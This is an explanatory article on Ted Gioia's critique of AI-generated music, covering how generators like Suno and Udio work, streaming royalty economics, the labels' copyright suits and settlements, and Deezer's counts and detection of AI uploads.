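# Ted Gioia's case against AI-generated music: Suno, Udio and mass uploads to streaming services

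## Who Ted Gioia is and what AI music generators do

Ted Gioia is an American music historian and critic who became known for his books on jazz. He now publishes mainly in *The Honest Broker*, his Substack newsletter, where he often writes about music made by artificial intelligence. He thinks this music is worse than what musicians make and spreads only because it is cheap, which lets somebody profit by doing without the musicians. Much of it comes from AI music generators, services that turn a text prompt into a finished recording, including vocals. The best known are Suno, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its smaller rival Udio, in New York. Some users upload the songs to streaming services such as Spotify, where they earn royalties from the same pool of money as everyone else's.

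### Gioia's quarrel with formula

Gioia was a high school student who played piano when he first went to a jazz club, the Lighthouse in Hermosa Beach, California. He later studied philosophy at Oxford and worked in management consulting and venture capital, which may explain why so much of his criticism concerns business models. In *the new counterculture*, an interview for the newsletter's own series, he told Jared that he began his first book, *The Imperfect Art*, on the day he left Oxford's philosophy programme. An agent said it was not a real jazz book, and at first it sold a few thousand copies. His third book sold hundreds of thousands. About five years before the interview, he put all his energy into Substack, and he has since refused freelance work that he could not also publish there. He decided to write the newsletter the way he talks to a trusted friend. This makes it lively, but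 a paragraph may mix checkable statements about money with jibes, and anyone who wants to test his claims has to separate them.

Gioia's objection to AI music rests on a view he set out before Suno or Udio existed. In *Ted Gioia on Music as Cultural Cloud Storage (Ep. 79)*, an October 2019 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the conflict between innovation and formula matters much more than the one between highbrow and lowbrow music. When a formula emerges, he said, everybody imitates it, and the repetition deadens the culture. His counterexample was the Beatles, who changed their sound so often that imitators could not keep up. By the time the Monkees' first television episode aired, the Beatles had moved on to something else. He argued that radio stations and record companies mostly reward musicians who keep to the formula, while the most creative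 work happens where genres meet. He was listening to more than a thousand new recordings a year at the time, so his complaint was at least well informed.

Artificial intelligence came up when Cowen asked what the next big thing in music would be. Gioia said technology companies were promising to find the perfect song for every moment of the day, and he expected them to fail. He pointed to the early 1950s, when record companies believed people wanted romantic ballads and mood music, and rock and roll overturned that belief five years later. Similarly, the gentle singer-songwriters of the early 1970s gave way to punk, disco and new wave. He thought people crave disruption, so a system that feeds them more of what they already like will sooner or later lose them.

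Two episodes are weak evidence for a law of musical history. The programme's introduction also goes slightly beyond what Gioia said in that exchange. It offers reasons AI will never create the perfect songs, but he was talking mainly about machines that choose songs. Applying his argument to machines that make songs requires assuming that generators can only produce more of the same formula, and whether that is true depends on how they work.

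### From a prompt to a recording

In WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, and a research scientist make a track without touching an instrument. They type "Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute" and refine the resulting rhythm with editing tools. According to Tianshi's *Suno* (2026), a company profile on an investment firm's research site, the simple mode takes a short description, such as a sad acoustic song about rain, and gives users two finished versions. The advanced mode also accepts the user's own lyrics, audio clips and voice recordings, and has sliders for how strange the song should be and how closely it should follow the requested style.

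The free plan allows up to ten songs a day, without commercial rights. For $10 a month, a subscriber gets up to 500 songs and the right to earn money from them on services such as Spotify. For $30 a month, the limit rises to 2,000 songs. Subscribers who use their full allowance pay two cents a song or less.

On 9 September 2026 Suno launched v6, a family of models to replace all its earlier ones. Users can now change a single lyric or chorus by describing the edit, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), and can prompt with images and video as well as text and audio. Suno has also capped the number of songs subscribers can download each month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. The cap matters here because users must download a song from Suno before they can earn money from it elsewhere.

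Suno and Udio disclose little about the design of their current systems, but published music models have a similar structure. The first component is a codec, a pair of neural networks that compresses sound and restores it. A CD stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each channel, far too many for a model to handle over a whole song. The codec replaces them with perhaps a few hundred tokens per second, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary of sound patterns.

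The second component is a model that predicts tokens. In training it receives recordings in tokenised form, together with text about them (genre, instruments, lyrics), and at each point it has to guess the next token from the ones before. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. If x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of a recording and c is its description, the model builds up the probability of the whole from these one-step guesses:

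p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

To make a new song, the program takes the user's prompt as c and draws tokens one at a time, at random according to the model's probabilities, until the song ends. The codec then turns the tokens into sound. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different songs. Bark, a speech and audio model that Suno released openly in 2023, works roughly this way. Other systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise in the compressed representation and removes it in steps, each guided by the text.

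Training changes the model's numbers, and the model generates music from those numbers rather than by looking up stored recordings, though it can sometimes reproduce stretches of its training music. The record companies' copyright suits concern how Suno and Udio originally came to copy that music. For v6, Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Axios that the training data combined licensed music from Warner, one of the three major record companies, with data from Suno's own users. The launch announcement left out which catalogues Suno used and how much of each. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) calls this omission significant.

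This gives Gioia's premise some support. A model that favours probable tokens leans towards the typical, and even Tianshi, writing for investors, concedes that the output closely resembles the training data and often lacks surprise. Suno also carries what it learns about users' preferences into each new generation of models, which probably has the same effect. But developers and users can counteract this tendency. A developer can flatten the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, and Suno offers a version called v6-wild for people who want less predictable results. Users can also write the lyrics themselves, discard weak versions and edit the rest. Plenty of human pop is formulaic too, as Gioia himself complained to Cowen.

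### How large the two companies are

Suno is far larger than Udio. In *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter*, Lazarus (2026) reported in July 2026 that Suno had over 100 million lifetime users, 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year). These figures had not changed since February, so the true ones are probably higher by now, but "lifetime users" includes everyone who tried the service once and left. According to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026), investors put in more than $400 million in June at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November.

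As of December 2025, Suno's users were generating about seven million songs a day, enough to match the size of Spotify's entire catalogue every two weeks. Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Suno twice, told Lazarus that Suno's real business is people making songs for their own enjoyment, not for an audience. She makes them for her son. She has a financial interest in the company, but her observation is plausible. If it is right, most of these songs are never uploaded to a streaming service, and musicians face fewer than seven million new competitors a day.

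Udio has about 25 employees, fewer users than Suno and much less capital, WBUR reported in February 2026. The only disclosed funding round that Tianshi lists for Udio raised $10 million, and Udio has published no user count. After settling with Universal Music in October 2025, Udio stopped users from downloading their own songs and began turning itself into a place where fans remix licensed music. It was still operating in July 2026, and Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that it is buying encryption for the songs it streams to users. The download ban matters more to Gioia's argument than Udio's size does. It keeps Udio's songs from competing on Spotify, so any recent flood of uploads is much more likely to come from Suno and other generators.

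### How a play becomes a payment

Musicians and labels usually put recordings on a streaming service through a distributor, which delivers the audio file with its title, credits and artist's name, and later collects the royalties. Constantin reports that since the September launch, songs made on Suno can become eligible for delivery through two established distributors, Believe and TuneCore. The streaming service depends on the information the uploader enters. In a statement to NPR (2025), Spotify blamed gaps in this supply chain for false releases under real musicians' names.

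The service sets aside part of its revenue, roughly two thirds in Spotify's case, for rights holders. This is the royalty pool. A common misunderstanding is that each play earns a fixed fee. Under the usual system a track earns a share of the pool equal to its share of all plays:

payment = royalty pool × (plays of the track ÷ all plays)

Suppose that the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and that listeners play tracks 200 million times. Each play is then worth half a cent, and a musician with 400,000 plays brings in $2,000 before the label or distributor takes its cut. Now suppose that tracks whose sound comes entirely from an AI generator get 10 million plays. These plays may add to the existing listening or replace some of it. If they replace some of it, the loss in this example is spread evenly over all musicians.

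| | No AI tracks | 10 million extra plays | 10 million replaced plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 200 million | 210 million | 200 million |
| The musician's plays | 400,000 | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| Value of one play | 0.50 cents | 0.48 cents | 0.50 cents |
| The musician's income | $2,000 | $1,905 | $1,900 |

The musician loses about 5% either way, even though no listeners have left in the middle column. But the loss comes from plays, so ten million uploads that nobody hears would not change the $2,000. The French service Deezer seems to reason the same way. Nova Southeastern University's *50,000 AI Music Tracks Are Uploaded to Deezer Everyday* reproduces a statement in which Deezer says it keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists to limit their effect on the pool.

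The calculation is more complicated on real services, which have separate pools for different countries and kinds of subscription. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. Without such a threshold, a song that costs two cents to generate would earn that back after four plays at the rate in the example.

Gioia's explanation of the financial incentives focuses more on the streaming services than on outside uploaders. In 2019 he told Conversations with Tyler that everyone in the old music business, from record labels to shops, did better when people enjoyed music more, whereas technology companies might give songs away to sell devices or advertising. He predicted that Spotify would become profitable by squeezing musicians. Spotify reported its first full-year profit for 2024, though that alone does not show that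 the profit came at musicians' expense. By September 2023 Gioia had extended his argument to AI. In a passage quoted in The Music Salon's *a grim dystopian musical future* (2023), he argued that AI tracks are more profitable for streaming platforms because the platforms can buy them for a flat fee or make their own at almost no cost.

Under this formula, if a stranger uploads an AI track and people listen to it, the pool stays the same size, so Spotify saves nothing and money moves from some rights holders to others. Spotify gains only if it owns the track or has paid for it on terms that reduce the royalty it owes. Evidence that outsiders are uploading AI music in bulk would therefore support Gioia's worry about musicians' income, but not his suspicion about the platforms' motives.

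### Gioia's main posts on AI music

Gioia's argument mostly concerns AI music in general, not Suno or Udio. Speaking to Jared, he said the head of "the big AI music company", which he did not name, had praised the productivity of releasing 100 tracks in a week. One of the posts below is about fake artists, which are names on a streaming service with no real performing act behind them. It is included because he later made much the same complaint about AI tracks.

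- **About the end of 2021:** Gioia presents a theme song for the newsletter, composed by AI. A reader's reference to the recent death of the festival promoter George Wein suggests the date. Another reader quotes his verdict that the music, like the Tin Man in *The Wizard of Oz*, lacks a heart, and objects that the Wizard measures a heart by how much others love you. AI music could pass that test if people grew fond of it.
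- **April 2022:** Gioia, in *The Fake Artists Problem Is Much Worse Than You Realize*, argues that streaming allows abuses beyond anything a music pirate imagined, since algorithms now steer a large part of song royalties.
- **12 June 2023:** Gioia (2023), in *Twelve Brutal Truths about AI Music*, suggests that lawyers might wipe out AI music altogether, and predicts that greedy heirs will put dead stars back to work. So far the lawsuits have produced licensing deals as well as continued litigation.
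- **September 2023:** "AI Is Defeated in Hollywood—But What About Music?" contains the argument about platform profits, along with the claim that AI music has no devoted fans.
- **Undated:** Gioia responds to a company's boast that it had generated 100 million songs. The guitarist Ottmar Liebert reproduces the opening in Liebert, in *The number of songs in the world doubled yesterday*. Suno's users now produce that many in about two weeks.
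- **March 2026:** The Honest Broker's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?* concerns fake releases under the names of living and dead jazz musicians, and calls on streaming services to give listeners a simple way to report them.

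## Training on recordings without consent, and the copyright suits

In the first of his "Twelve Brutal Truths" of June 2023, Gioia suggested that lawyers might wipe out AI music. He wrote that AI can create new songs only by "learning (= stealing?)" from old ones, so a few court cases could destroy the economic basis of the whole business. He considered juries so unpredictable that they might do anything after a few hours with the subject. But he added that nobody could count on this outcome, and that the legal status of AI music would take time to sort out.

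Hardly anyone, least of all Suno, disputes that AI music generators learned from existing recordings. In 2024, record companies asked two American courts to decide whether training on those recordings without consent infringes copyright, and neither court has ruled on the question yet.

### The suits of June 2024

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno and Udio on 24 June 2024, a year after Gioia's post. They filed against Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in the Southern District of New York, in what the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the first action of its kind against a music generator (*Major American Music Labels Sue Generative AI Music Platforms*, 2024). Their central allegation is that the services copied "decades worth of the world's most popular sound recordings" and used the copies to generate imitations (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

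The labels could not see the training data, so they tested the generators with prompts designed to reproduce famous songs. For Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", they gave Suno the song's lyrics and a description of 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Listen to the AI-generated ripoff songs that got Udio and Suno sued*, linked to a three-minute compilation of such results and found it pretty damning. Supplying the lyrics steers a model towards the original, so these examples are poor evidence of what ordinary users get. But a model that reproduces a song's melody when the prompt didn't include it has very probably trained on the song, or at least on a cover of it.

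The labels needed that evidence because US law gives the owner of a sound recording no claim against someone who records an imitation of it, however close. A track that merely sounds like Chuck Berry does not infringe the label's copyright in his recording, though the songwriter holds a separate copyright in the composition. The labels' case rests mainly on the copies that Suno and Udio made to train their models.

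Another law firm's summary, Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, lists what the labels wanted: declarations that the companies had used their recordings without permission, injunctions against further training on them, and damages of $150,000 for each recording. The labels did not ask for a preliminary injunction to restrain the companies while the case was pending, so Suno was free to keep growing during the litigation.

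### Is learning infringing?

Suno's chief executive replied on 1 August 2024 in *The Future of Music* (Shulman, 2024). He wrote that Suno trained on medium- and high-quality music from the open internet, some of which the major labels owned. But he argued that "learning is not infringing" and compared the model to a kid who listens religiously to rock music and then writes new rock songs. He added that people use Suno to make original songs, not to get a free copy of an existing one, and that the labels had tried to stop every innovation from sampling to streaming.

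The analogy omits that a developer has to copy the recordings before a model can train on them, whereas a teenager can learn from the radio without copying anything. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless a defence applies, and the defence here is fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The second and third generally favour the labels, since songs are creative works and the companies took whole recordings, so the argument is mostly about purpose and market effect.

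Suno argues that it copied the recordings to build something new, in a process the public never sees. The labels reply that its product makes music for the same listeners. In *The music industry is coming for AI*, Allyn said on NPR in July 2024 that it was not clear the courts would side with the labels.

Market harm is a harder question. Usually a copy harms the market by replacing the original, but Shulman is probably right that few people open Suno to get a bootleg of "Johnny B. Goode". The labels therefore rely on a theory lawyers call market dilution, which holds that a generator harms the market by filling it with new tracks that compete with the originals, even if no track copies a particular song.

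Two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution within days of each other in June 2025, both in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training a language model was fair use. He dismissed the dilution objection with almost the same analogy as Shulman's, that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria found that the comparison didn't fit, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence that it was happening to them.

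Chhabria's argument is more persuasive. The schoolchild comparison leaves out scale, and the fourth factor concerns market effects, which depend on scale. The theory also fits music better than books, since streamed tracks divide one royalty pool and any loss is easier to trace. The labels still have to prove any such loss. Their second complaint against Suno cites a Deezer finding that AI tracks exceeded half of daily uploads in July 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how often the tracks were played.

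The judge in the music publishers' suit over Anthropic's use of song lyrics has since given mixed signals. In October 2026 he or she appeared open to fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

How Suno obtained the music may matter as much as how it used it. Suno cites *Bartz* in its defence, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The precedent is awkward for Suno because Alsup treated Anthropic's training separately from its downloading and keeping of pirated books, and he did not excuse the piracy. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

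The labels accuse Suno of "stream-ripping", which means saving a permanent file of something YouTube only streams. YouTube hinders this with a "rolling cipher", a changing code that the player must solve before it can fetch the audio. US law separately prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a work, and the Massachusetts court has let the labels' claim under that rule proceed. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court hearing a suit by independent artists adopted the same reasoning. Both courts found the allegations plausible but did not decide whether Suno broke the law. Courts have mostly refused to accept fair use as a defence for breaking such locks, so Suno could lose over the downloads even if its training is ruled fair use.

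### Settlements, licences and a defeat in Munich

Before a judge had ruled on these arguments, two of the three major labels began to settle. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner also settled with Udio that year, and then with Suno on 25 November, as SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025) reported. Two weeks earlier, Warner had been accusing Suno of building its models on unlicensed recordings. It then licensed its catalogue for Suno's future models and also sold Suno its concert-listings service, Songkick.

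The v6 models followed in September 2026. Brody told Axios that the agreements behind them share revenue with rights holders, but he would not disclose the terms. One of the new partners, the distributor Believe, had been blocking songs made with Suno as recently as April 2026.

Universal and Sony argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. One possible route is the user data in v6's training set. If that data includes songs generated by Suno's earlier models, v6 has learned indirectly from the disputed recordings. Whether that is infringement is a new question. If it is, any developer would find it difficult to start over with a non-infringing model.

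Suno's one clear defeat came at the end of July 2026, when the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which licenses songwriters' works in Germany. Green (2026), in *Humans 1, AI 0*, reports that GEMA used prompts to get recognisable versions of songs including Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Suno argued that its model had learned patterns and stored no songs, but the court rejected this because the model could reproduce the songs. It held that Europe's exception for text and data mining covers temporary copies for analysis, not memorisation, and that training in the United States did not protect a tool offered in Europe. Suno must disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages, though it said it was considering an appeal.

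Green reads this as a clear judgment that training without a licence is illegal. The reasoning he reports is narrower, since it depends on the model's ability to reproduce the songs. The Munich court might be more lenient toward a generator that could not reproduce them. GEMA also had an advantage over the American labels because it represents the writers of melodies and lyrics, so it could sue over a close imitation alone.

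### What the second American suit could cost

The first suit against Suno named only 560 recordings. After the exchange of evidence gave the labels access to Suno's training data, they identified far more and asked to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate suit. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) that the labels filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings.

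This greatly changes the financial risk. US law ordinarily allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the defendant infringed wilfully. Multiplying these amounts by the number of recordings gives the following range.

| Award per recording | First suit: 560 recordings | Second suit: 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $420,000 | $45 million |
| $30,000 | $16.8 million | $1.8 billion |
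| $150,000 | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

Suno could pay the maximum in the first suit from less than four months' revenue at its February rate. The maximum in the second, $9 billion, is well above the company's $5.4 billion valuation. An award that large is unlikely, because the labels would have to prove ownership and wilful infringement for every recording, and Suno contests both the registrations and the claim that it did anything unlawful. Gioia's remark about juries has some basis, since either side can ask a jury to set these damages. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded the major labels $1 billion against the internet provider Cox over about 10,000 works, or nearly $100,000 each, but an appeals court later threw out the award.

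Suno answered the new complaint on 20 October. It admitted showing its models millions of recordings and obtaining audio from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free downloading program, but denied that this was unlawful. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026), Suno pleads fair use first, and also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music. Because the admissions resolve much of the factual dispute about how Suno got its music, the remaining questions are mostly legal.

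Ten days later Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The request seems reasonable because the facts and defences overlap, and Saylor had said in August that a parallel case could wait. Granting it would also delay a decision on the $9 billion at stake. The same day Saylor moved the deadline for motions that could decide the first case to 22 June 2027, as PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. Tech Times had expected a fair use ruling in the summer of 2026. Neither the Suno nor the Udio case has produced one, and the new schedule makes one unlikely before the second half of 2027.

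Udio's case is no further along. Sony is the only major still suing it, and filed a second suit in July 2026 alleging infringement of 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that the judge in the original case has ordered Udio to hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the resulting tracks by 18 December, and that the parties have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative. The sample should be better evidence than the prompts the labels wrote in 2024, because it will show how often ordinary users get something close to an existing recording.

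The music publisher Round Hill also sued Suno in August. Owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued the company in November, according to Chen (2026) in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

Three and a half years after Gioia's post, lawyers have changed AI music but not killed it. Suno and Udio have both turned towards licensed music, and Suno now shares revenue with companies that used to sue or block it. Gioia saw litigation as a way to destroy the business, but the labels have also used it to bargain for a share, which makes his original forecast less likely to come true. If Saylor rejects fair use, the damages could still bankrupt Suno, but other companies could go on selling generators trained on licensed music. Gioia's aside that the law would take some time has proved much more accurate than his headline.

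### Whether licences protect musicians or labels

Gioia's larger concern is working musicians, and a licence helps them only if the money or the control reaches them. Thurlow, in *Why This Messy Suno/ WMG Deal Is Still a Big Win*, defends the Warner deal as a win for musicians despite Suno's record. The deal lets artists choose whether to lend their names, voices, likenesses and compositions to new features on Suno. Before the deal, Suno was using recordings from the open internet without paying anyone, so an artist who opts in and gets a share is better off.

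But that choice concerns the new features. Thurlow lists the licence to train on Warner's catalogue as a separate term, and Warner granted it. If a singer's contract lets Warner license her recordings, she could presumably refuse to let subscribers use her voice and still have her recordings used for training. Believe's arrangement sounds closer to real consent, since Suno is adding music from "participating" artists. It also reaches independent musicians who have no major label to negotiate for them.

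Session musicians are in an even weaker position, because they usually own none of the copyright and rely on their union contract for protection. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, which has 70,000 members, sued Universal and Warner under that contract. The case centres on the contract's "new use" provision, as Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* explains. Roughly, a label must pay the players again if it uses a recording in a way the original agreement didn't cover. The union says licensing recordings for AI training is such a use. It is suing both companies over their deals with Udio, and Warner over its deal with Suno as well, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026).

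The union alleges that the labels received "significant compensation" for past infringement and for the new licences but shared none of it with the musicians, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. In an amended complaint of 24 July, the union says the labels licensed members' work "without compensation or credit", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. These are allegations, and the amount of money involved can't be determined because the terms are undisclosed. Still, the suit is good evidence that musicians are not automatically paid when labels are. A victory on the "new use" provision would bring session players a fee, but probably no right to keep their playing out of a model.

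Grammy-winning songwriter Jason Isbell filed a proposed class action against Suno on 31 August 2026 with David Lowery of the band Cracker and two other musicians. The 84-page *Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes no copyright claim, as Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* points out. Instead, the musicians accuse Suno of commercially exploiting their identities. They say that when given a musician's name, it produces a song, a description and a cover image that evoke that person. They also say it captures and stores "voiceprints", the identifying characteristics of a voice.

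This approach avoids the questions of fair use and who owns the recordings. A label can license a recording it owns, but the plaintiffs say Suno's licences do not cover the performer's identity. Sixteen more plaintiffs joined on 24 November, including the Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore, whose heirs are objecting in court, unlike the greedy heirs in Gioia's prediction.

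The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the amended complaint. This seems to mean only that the motion addressed a complaint that had since been replaced, and Suno can move to dismiss again. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, concludes that prompting by name is becoming a major legal liability, which is premature.

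In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs say Suno's v6 responded to "Willie Colón" with trombone salsa and put his name, spelled with the accent, into the lyrics. Yet Shulman had written in 2024 that Suno disallowed artist-based descriptions. A spokesperson now says that current models convert an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics. Even if so, a user can type in a musician's name and get music in roughly that musician's style, without the musician agreeing to it or earning anything from it.

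## How mass uploads affect musicians' income

A track can reduce musicians' income by taking plays from their music, even if it doesn't imitate them. In several posts between 2022 and 2024, Gioia went further and argued that streaming platforms profit from music that costs them little, so their algorithms steer listeners towards it and working musicians lose royalties. He first made this argument about music that people had written and played, and only later applied it to AI.

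### Cheap music before and after AI

In an April 2022 post, Gioia traced the problem of fake artists to passive listening. People ask a digital assistant for music to study or exercise to, and pay little attention to who is playing. He searched Spotify for jazz, opened the first playlist and recognised only two names in the first 15 tracks. One of the unfamiliar artists, Hara Noda, had almost four million plays for one track and about four thousand for another. Noda seemed to be a real drummer and producer in Sweden, so Gioia attributed the difference to the playlist.

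Gioia relied on an anonymous insider for the business side, and said he couldn't verify the insider's claims. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter had better evidence, which Music Business Worldwide's *Remember Spotify’s fake artists?* summarises. The newspaper obtained a list of 830 artist names linked to Firefly Entertainment, a Swedish label with annual revenue of about $7 million. At least 495 of them had music on Spotify's own playlists, and the reporters checked only 100 of several thousand playlists. Just 20 songwriters wrote the music for more than 500 of the names. Firefly's chief executive denied any relationship with Spotify that could affect the playlists.

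The investigation supports Gioia's claim about steering, since hundreds of obscure acts don't get onto Spotify's playlists unless someone puts them there. Its evidence about motive is weaker. According to Gioia's insider, labels pay the composers of such tracks a flat fee, or a small advance and a reduced royalty, which saves the labels money. People in the industry have long suspected that Spotify also pays a lower rate for these tracks, but Music Business Worldwide's account includes no proof of it. Another Swedish newspaper, Svenska Dagbladet, reported something closer to what Gioia suspects, that Spotify itself commissioned instrumental music for its chillout playlists from the musician Christer Sandelin in 2015. Spotify had publicly denied an earlier report that it commissioned such music.

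By September 2023 Gioia was making the same case about AI. In a passage quoted by The Music Salon, he argued that people won't seek out AI tracks, so platforms need to make listeners "as passive and indifferent as possible" to get the savings. In *CEOs Go to War Against Creatives*, Gioia (2024) pointed to a tweet in which Spotify's chief executive put the cost of "creating content" at "close to zero", and took this way of talking as a sign that a boss wants to replace musicians with AI. But under the royalty formula, Spotify saves nothing when an outsider uploads a cheaply made track.

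Gioia's argument fits a platform that makes its own tracks, as Tencent Music, which runs streaming services in China, has done. The company said it had generated about 1,000 tracks with AI and that one had passed 100 million streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *100 million AI-generated tracks have been created by music platform Mubert*.

Spotify has given a different reason to welcome AI music. On an earnings call in April 2026, its co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said the growing catalogue was "good for a company that aggregates content", because it makes recommendations more important. Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, takes this to mean that the more music there is, the more listeners need Spotify to navigate it. A larger catalogue costs more to store, and Ingham estimates that Spotify's annual cloud and IT costs have risen by about €183 million since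 it went public in 2018. But Spotify made an operating profit of $2.5 billion in 2025, so it can easily afford a larger catalogue.

### How many AI tracks arrive

Gioia was at first "not overly alarmed" by the number of new songs. In The Honest Broker's *How Many New Songs Are Released Each Day?* (2023), he traced the count from 40,000 a day on Spotify in 2019 to about 123,000 a day on SoundCloud. The data company Luminate estimated 120,000 a day across streaming services in early 2023, according to Om.co's *The Number of Songs Uploaded Every Day Will Shock You* (2023). Gioia wrote that he would be happy in a society where many people made their own music, and he blamed arts institutions for funding ever more supply while neglecting audiences. But he asked who needed AI songs when humans were already making so many.

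Gioia sounded more alarmed later in 2023, when Mubert, which supplies background music on demand, boasted of 100 million AI songs. In the opening that Liebert reproduces, he wrote that a bot had matched thousands of years of human creativity "in a flash". One of Liebert's readers objected that the figure was a running total, over several years, of tracks customers had requested. According to Music In Africa's *AI music platform Mubert generates 100 million tracks*, the figure combined 56 million tracks created by users with 44.2 million streaming sessions. It is therefore a poor measure of how many AI songs were competing with musicians on Spotify.

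Deezer's figures are much more useful, because it has checked the music it receives for AI since January 2025. The table combines figures from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* (2026), Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* and three Deezer announcements: Deezer (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

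| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | – |

AI uploads grew ninefold in 17 months, while uploads of other tracks barely changed. As Ingham points out, AI tracks have added to human music rather than displaced it. Deezer's headline that AI tracks made up more than half of uploads was true only on peak days.

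*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the latest figure, from October, as still "nearly 90,000" a day. But the wording repeats the July announcement, so this may not be a new count. According to the same release, Deezer had excluded 42 million AI tracks from recommendations by August 2026. Deezer had detected 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 120,000 a day. That is more than any daily figure Deezer has published. Deezer doesn't explain the difference, but it may also have been checking older uploads.

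In September 2025, Gioia wrote in *Spotify Backs Down*, "We are winning the war against AI slop" (Gioia, 2025). He was talking about resistance among the public and inside organisations, which could grow even as uploads do. On uploads alone, his side has been losing, since Deezer now receives three times as many AI tracks as it did then.

### What Deezer's detector catches

AI music generators leave faint traces in the sound, including regular peaks at certain frequencies, that real recordings rarely contain. People usually can't hear these traces, but software can detect them. It can also identify which generator made a track, because the pattern differs between generators. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With about 95,000 human tracks uploaded each day, that would mean fewer than ten false alarms. Deezer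 applies the AI label to whole albums, which it says further reduces errors.

A test by University of Chicago researchers broadly supports these numbers. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source version of the detector on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human ones, and it classified 99.6% of them correctly. But Deezer's own researchers, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), had warned in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could defeat such a detector. Wu and colleagues got 20 altered Suno songs past Deezer's detector, so Deezer's counts probably miss songs whose uploaders try to hide that they are AI-generated.

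The counts also leave out songs that musicians made partly with AI. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) covers a study that included AI-assisted tracks in its total of nearly 40%. Submitters had labelled about a third of those tracks as human-made.

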